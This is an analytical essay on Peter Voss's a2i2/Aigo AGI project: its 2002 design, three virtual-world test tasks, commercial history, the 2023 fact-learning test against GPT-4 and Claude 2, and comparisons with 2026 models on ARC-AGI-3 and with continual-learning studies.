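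GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test's unfamiliar games. ARC Prize (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains that the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The harness used for the 99.9% score that AGI Society reports also condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. At the maximum setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6% with this harness and 62.7% with the standard one, so changing the harness alone added about 36 points. The 99.9% score came from a different effort setting. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported a score of 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a special harness.

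Models can also keep what they learn in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions. The agent records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with no training on the test games.

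In these cases the system adapts to the task, but the model's weights do not change. If someone deletes the notes, the next game starts from the same point as the first. Files can last indefinitely, so the model can accumulate knowledge in them, but it has to find and reread that knowledge each time, and can store only what it manages to write down. a2i2's engine stored everything lasting that it learned in the same network it used for recognition.

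Writing knowledge into a model's weights is still difficult. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Retention depended on how they trained the later facts, and how they had taught the earlier one made no clear difference. The forgotten facts also left traces. Even when the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in likelihood it had gained from training.

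*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating another small model. One method, which only rewrites the model's instructions, improved financial question answering by almost 40% but lost nearly all of the gain after a biology task. Only one method, which trains each new version of the model to stay close to the previous one, finished all three tasks at or above the untrained model's level. But methods of this kind struggled to replace outdated facts, which reinforcement learning did best. Both studies used models with at most eight billion parameters, so they do not measure what the leading systems can do. But they support a narrower version of Voss's complaint, that the standard ways of training a network still make it hard to add lasting knowledge piece by piece.

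Developers also have a reason to keep weights fixed. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights. Voss's engine would have the same problem because it would change slightly every day.

A year in one job would show whether a system's notes can replace lasting internal change, provided that nobody retrained it and its tasks depended more and more on skills it had learned there. Voss's objection would fail if a model with fixed weights and good notes improved as much as a new employee would. If the model levelled off because it could not put some of those skills into words, he would have been right that a general intelligence has to keep changing internally.

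### Animal abilities before language

Voss wanted animal-level cognition to come before language because he thought that words get their meaning from concepts a system already has. He counted attempts to get meaningful conversation out of an isolated network of symbols among AI's costly disappointments. The way children learn supports his case. They spend many months looking, grasping and moving before they say much, and can then learn a word like "cup" from a few examples because they already know what cups are. A system without such experience has to work out what words refer to from text alone, and language models need far more words than any child hears.

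Developers of language models nevertheless trained them on text first, and generally added images and actions later. The models learned to do research mathematics without first acquiring anything like the abilities of a dog, probably because text records concepts people have already formed, so a learner can pick up much of their structure without repeating the experience behind them. What the models learned also carries over to settings much like a2i2's two-dimensional virtual world, such as ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI describes as a set of 2D puzzle games. The models can use ordinary computers too, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Voss and Jovanović suggested in 2023 that a view of a PC desktop, some text or sound, and control of a mouse and keyboard might be enough for a highly effective AGI.

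Voss's argument for the order in which to build abilities also conflicts with his aeroplane analogy. Much of his evidence is about how human intelligence evolved and how it develops in children, yet he held that engineers should not limit themselves to nature's designs. Engineers who can ignore how a brain works can also build its abilities in a different order.

The success of text-first training counts heavily against Voss's claim that his route to AGI was the most direct one, and against his description of language as a sideshow. It does not rule out his route, because more than one may lead to AGI. Voss and Jovanović suggest that no project has yet combined the right theory with enough money, and text-first systems have had far more money and computing power. But in 2002 Voss expected much more modest prototypes to prove the concept, so lack of funding explains less than it might seem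 to. He could also reply that text-first systems have not reached AGI in his sense, because they do not yet keep learning by themselves. Marcus, too, expects GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Voss's company did not follow the animal-first approach long enough to settle the question. Voss and Jovanović write that early versions had vision, sound and touch in a simulated environment, while later commercial versions concentrated on speech and text. By 2023 the system no longer supported any other input or output. Even their plan to restore pattern learning put advanced language before actions, and called for language models and Wikipedia to help the system acquire knowledge.

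Voss took animal-level learning to be the foundation of general intelligence. Someone could test this by teaching language to two copies of a system after only one had learned to perceive and act in a world without words. If the copy with that experience needed much less language to reach the same understanding, Voss would be right about the foundation, even if a text-first system reached AGI sooner.

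## How the system was tested and what results were published

Voss proposed to test the a2i2 engine on three tasks in its two-dimensional virtual world. He conceded that other programs had performed such tasks many times, but he considered it significant for one engine to learn all three without any task-specific programming or settings.

### Three tasks in a virtual world

The adaptive security monitor watches a simulated factory or office through video screens and alarm panels. The scene is detailed but has little movement. Its normal state is classed as green, minor or familiar disturbances as yellow, and major or unknown ones as red. The engine has to learn green by scanning the scene at different resolutions, and yellow from samples that a trainer shows it. It must report everything else as red. It normally scans at low resolution, and has to learn to look more closely when something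 is wrong, because it needs the extra detail to tell yellow from red. If the building changes, or the system moves to a completely different one, it should need only further exposure to retrain.

Much of this suits an engine that stores patterns and measures how far each new input is from them. Red is any input that matches neither green nor yellow, so the engine doesn't need examples of disasters. Changing the resolution is harder because the engine has to learn that adjusting its own senses is useful.

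The sight assistant controls a movable "eye" that looks around simulated rooms. A trainer first teaches it sound commands for moving the eye and spoken names for selected objects. It must then obey the commands and name at least a hundred objects, which vary in colour, size, shape and movement and appear against different backgrounds. The trainer can add new names, objects and rooms at any time. This tests whether the engine can connect sounds with images and actions, and whether it can keep learning without forgetting earlier names.

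In the maze explorer, the engine sets the speed and direction of a creature in a world of objects, some moving and some solid. The designers have marked certain kinds of object as good or bad, but the creature has to learn which are which. Its goal is to get around obstacles and bad objects and reliably reach good ones hidden from view. An operator can also train it to perform behaviours on command. Of the three tasks, this one depends most on exploration and learning from delayed rewards.

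The ban on task-specific programming follows from Voss's definition of general intelligence as the ability to acquire skills. A programmer could write a good maze solver in 2002, but its success would reflect the programmer's understanding of mazes. A single engine that learned all three tasks by itself would be much better evidence of general ability.

Under this criterion, a high score would not be enough, because an observer would also need to know what the programmers had changed between tasks. They could help the system without writing a maze solver, for example by supplying ready-made actions in a configuration script or writing a feature extractor that measured exactly what distinguished the sight assistant's objects. In a convincing demonstration, the programmers would freeze the software and let outsiders design the worlds. Voss also doesn't specify whether one trained engine had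 to retain all three skills or whether each task could start with a fresh copy. Retaining all three would be harder, since a noise tolerance that suits the security monitor might cause the sight assistant to merge objects it has to name separately.

a2i2 built configurable test utilities for automated training and evaluation, and supplemented them with manual experiments. Voss says that these tests helped to refine the way the algorithms and settings interacted. But he gives no scores for the three tasks, and doesn't say that the engine had completed any of them. Apart from the hundred objects, he sets no numerical targets either, such as an acceptable error rate or a limit on the number of training examples.

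Voss gives only one performance figure, which is for speed. The engine processed several complex patterns a second with over a million stored features, on one PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory, before the team had optimised the software. If each complex pattern has a hundred features, a million features would make ten thousand patterns. Several patterns a second would be too slow to analyse every frame of live video, but could be enough for a simulation that waits for the engine. The figure suggests that the engine's memory was still usable with a million features, but it doesn't measure how often the engine recognised a pattern correctly.

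### From prototype to call centre

By December 2002, four months after the essay went online, Voss wanted full-time staff to design the training and testing tasks and analyse the results. In April 2005, Dienes announced in the job notice that a2i2 had recently moved from research and prototyping to full-scale development, after more than three years of work on a proof of concept. The new chief technical officer would manage up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists, and the engine would target high-level cognitive ability. The company evidently thought its prototype was good enough to build on, but it does not seem to have published the test results behind that decision.

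In a December 2005 lecture, which appears in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues, 2006), Voss forecast that AGI would arrive in less than ten years. The company itself projected three to six years, or between the end of 2008 and the end of 2011. Voss argued that all the pieces were available and that nobody needed to invent any fundamental technology. He warned the audience that they might find no support for such claims in the AI literature, because most researchers worked in very narrow fields.

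a2i2 completed what it called its first-generation AGI engine in 2008, according to Futurism, and launched its commercial business. In a 2026 interview, Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, Voss describes the technology of that period as a "proto-AGI" that could think, reason and learn like a human to a limited extent. Its commercial use was answering telephones. Voss's pitch, as he put it in Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, was that people hate getting a computer when they call a company, and that his would make them "hate it less".

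Voss told Futurism that commercialisation had helped to validate the company's approach but had shifted its attention entirely to specific solutions for customers, and that "our AGI research was essentially halted." He told Emerj that commercial pressure makes a company's AI narrower because hard-coding human knowledge is always a quicker and cheaper way to get good results. For example, if callers to a telephone company keep saying that their line is dead, a programmer can quickly write a rule that sends them to the repairs department. Teaching an engine what a telephone line is might take months, and the callers would notice no difference. Each hard-coded rule improves the product but makes it harder to tell how much the general engine contributes, so commercial success is weak validation of the approach.

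Voss and his colleagues sold the call-centre business, whose investors did not share his interest in AGI. AGI Innovations then raised $4 million and began a 30-month project to build a next-generation prototype combining language understanding with perceptual grounding. Voss talked to Emerj about time frames of 18 months and three years for near-human AGI with commercial uses. Around 2019, by Voss's account, a dedicated AGI prototype "delivered several impressive demos", but shortly afterwards the company went back to commercial work. It added many hand-written rules for language, logic and business to make the system competent in call centres quickly. Voss says the company knowingly stepped into the "Narrow AI Trap".

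The 2005 forecast was wrong, since no AGI had arrived by the end of 2011, or by the end of 2015. In Voss's defence, he had planned for a much larger team, and research largely stopped just as the three-to-six-year period began. He told Boom Room that he still thinks AGI was achievable twenty years ago, with a lot of money and effort. The halt explains why the company did not finish on time, but it also meant nobody found out whether the remaining work was just engineering.

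### The 2023 test against GPT-4 and Claude 2

The company's most informative published result is from the end of August 2023. Voss and Jovanović gave Aigo and two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, 419 simple statements in ordinary English and then asked 737 questions about the statements, some of which corrected earlier ones. For example, they told the systems that Tina wanted a dog and a cat, and then that she only wanted a cat. To answer correctly, a system had to replace the old fact instead of just adding the new one.

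Aigo scored 88.89%, Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored less than 1%. An answer counted as correct if it was on topic, grammatical, and right according to the correct source of information. Voss and Jovanović call this a "reasonable human standard". The first two percentages do not quite fit a test of 737 questions, since 655 correct answers would be 88.87% and 260 would be 35.28%. The scorers may have left out some questions or given partial credit.

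GPT-4's result is probably closer to a failed run than to a measurement. Voss and Jovanović write that it was unable to perform the test, and that the version they used had a context window of 8,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the window limits how much text the model can consider at once. If each statement took 12 tokens and each reply 20, the statements and replies would total about 13,400 tokens, and many of the early facts would have dropped out of the window before the first question. However, the later facts would still have been there, and GPT-4 should have been able to answer some questions about them. It got at most seven right, which suggests that something else went wrong too.

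If each question and answer took another 30 tokens, the whole session would come to around 35,000 tokens, well within Claude 2's context window of 100,000, so the size of the window does not explain its score. Models of that period often overlooked facts in the middle of a long text, and may also have mixed up old and corrected statements. Aigo did much better at this after hearing each fact once and without retraining, which is evidence that it could learn facts incrementally.

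The comparison would have been fairer if the language models had also been given a place to store the facts. Existing software could already save statements in a database, find the relevant ones, and give them to a model with each question. GPT-4 would have needed only two sentences to answer a question about Tina's pets. If it had then matched Aigo, the gap would have been due to memory, not understanding. Voss and Jovanović could reply that they wanted to test the products in their standard form, and that ordinary users did not have such a set-up.

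A bigger problem is that the company tested its own product. It chose the facts and questions, and judged the answers by a standard that left some room for interpretation. Voss and Jovanović don't say in the paper whether the scorers knew which system had given each answer. A test of storing and correcting simple facts also favors a system built around an updatable knowledge graph.

Voss and Jovanović write that an external party should ideally develop the benchmarks, to reduce the risk of testing what a system can do instead of what it should be able to do. But they also want this party to understand the system's theory well, and they want the tests to fit that theory, the system's senses and its curriculum. Such tests make sense for tracking one project's progress but are much less suitable for comparing rival approaches, because each side could choose a test that fits its own theory.

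### What the speed test measured

Voss and Jovanović also timed how long Aigo's knowledge graph and Neo4j, a commercial graph database, took to find a node. A million searches took Aigo 446 milliseconds and Neo4j 747,017, so Aigo was about 1,670 times as fast. Neo4j took about 0.7 to 0.8 milliseconds per search whether it ran a thousand searches or a million. This would be expected if most of that time was spent sending a request to a separate program and receiving the answer. Aigo avoids that delay because its graph is in the memory of the program that uses it.

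Speed matters for this design because learning, recognition and reasoning all require constant searches of the graph. If answering a question required 10,000 searches, Aigo would complete them in about five milliseconds, while Neo4j would take more than seven seconds, which is too slow for a conversation.

The test measures how fast the system retrieves nodes, not how intelligent it is. A graph full of false statements would be just as fast as an accurate one, and the system can find a node without working out which node is relevant, combining it with others or noticing a contradiction. The test also does not cover approximate pattern matching, which was central to the 2002 design but which the 2023 system no longer supported at a low level. Voss later told Boom Room that the graph was a thousand times faster than any commercially available graph database, although the published test compares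 it with only one.

### Whether the later systems test the 2002 design

The system that Voss and Jovanović tested in 2023 kept some important parts of the original plan. It stored its knowledge in a single graph that all its cognitive functions used, and it could add to that graph during a conversation. The test results therefore support the idea that a system with such a graph can learn facts as they arrive.

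The version of Aigo tested lacked most of what was distinctive about how the 2002 engine was supposed to learn. Commercial work had left it with hand-written rules, no low-level vectors and no senses beyond speech and text. It also began the test with ready-made concepts such as "red" and "small", which the 2002 engine would have had to learn from sensor readings. Voss and Legg's objection that Cyc lacked grounding applies equally to this version of Aigo, which knew about Tina's cat only from sentences.

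Voss had called concept formation one of the key tests of intelligence, but it was on the company's to-do list in both 2002 and 2023. The 2023 system was a better product than the 2002 prototype, but it may have been further from forming concepts. The prototype was already supposed to cluster patterns automatically, whereas the 2023 system first had to regain its pattern learning.

The published evidence therefore doesn't test the original design. The early engines were closest to it but have no published task scores, while the system that does have scores had lost many of the mechanisms that Voss thought would make it general. Neither its 88.89% score nor its commercial rules show whether those mechanisms work.

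### Aigo's current programme

Voss's latest written account of the project, *The Secret is Out*, is undated but probably from the winter of 2025–26. In it, he writes that the company returned to pure AGI development in late 2024 and started the current project "just over a year ago". A reader's comment below the post links to an image filed under January 2026, which is consistent with that estimate.

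According to the post, the team took its latest commercial engine, removed all the hand-written rules and specialised code, and restored vision and other perceptual input. It has since trained the system to roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- to four-year-old child, using less than ten person-years of work and spending nothing on cloud training. The team is now working towards the level of a five-year-old. About half of its twelve members are what Voss calls "AI psychologists", who write the curriculum and design tests of the system's understanding.

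If the rules really are gone, this version is a better test of Voss's ideas than the one from 2023. It still departs from the 2002 plan, which started with animal-level intelligence, because the training follows child development from age three onward and includes language from the start.

The child's age is hard to interpret as a measurement, because a system might match a three-year-old at one ability, such as following a story, and fail at others, such as finding a hidden toy or recognising a friend in a new coat. Voss writes that the team checks each milestone with its own benchmarks and with industry-standard cognitive tests, but he does not name the tests or give any scores. He also lists theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs, among the abilities that still need to improve. Many children pass simple tests of this at around four, so the comparison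 probably covers only some of a child's abilities.

Voss also says the commercial version has brought in more than $100 million in enterprise revenue. This suggests that businesses found it useful, but they paid for the version with the hand-written rules, so the revenue is not evidence that the new one works.

Voss estimates that the company could reach adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months if it had about 50 more people. He sees no fundamental theoretical or technical obstacles, much as he did in 2005. At the time of the Boom Room interview, he was still looking for an investor to lead the next funding round, and the commercial business had been on hold for 18 months.

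Outside researchers have catalogued the project but do not seem to have evaluated it. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, list AGI Innovations, as AGi3, among 72 active projects. They kept a separate list of organisations that professed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, so they evidently found AGi3's activity more substantial. AGi3 was one of three projects that openly stated profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on public information and did not assess how much technical progress any project had made.

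ARC-AGI-3 is now a suitable outside test. AGI Society notes that it gives the system no instructions in words. Voss's maze explorer learned in much the same way, by finding out which objects helped or hindered it. Using ARC-AGI-3 would also address the problem of a company writing its own questions, and its 2D games should suit a system that runs on one ordinary computer. There are published scores for GPT-6 Astra, but there do not appear to be any for Aigo.
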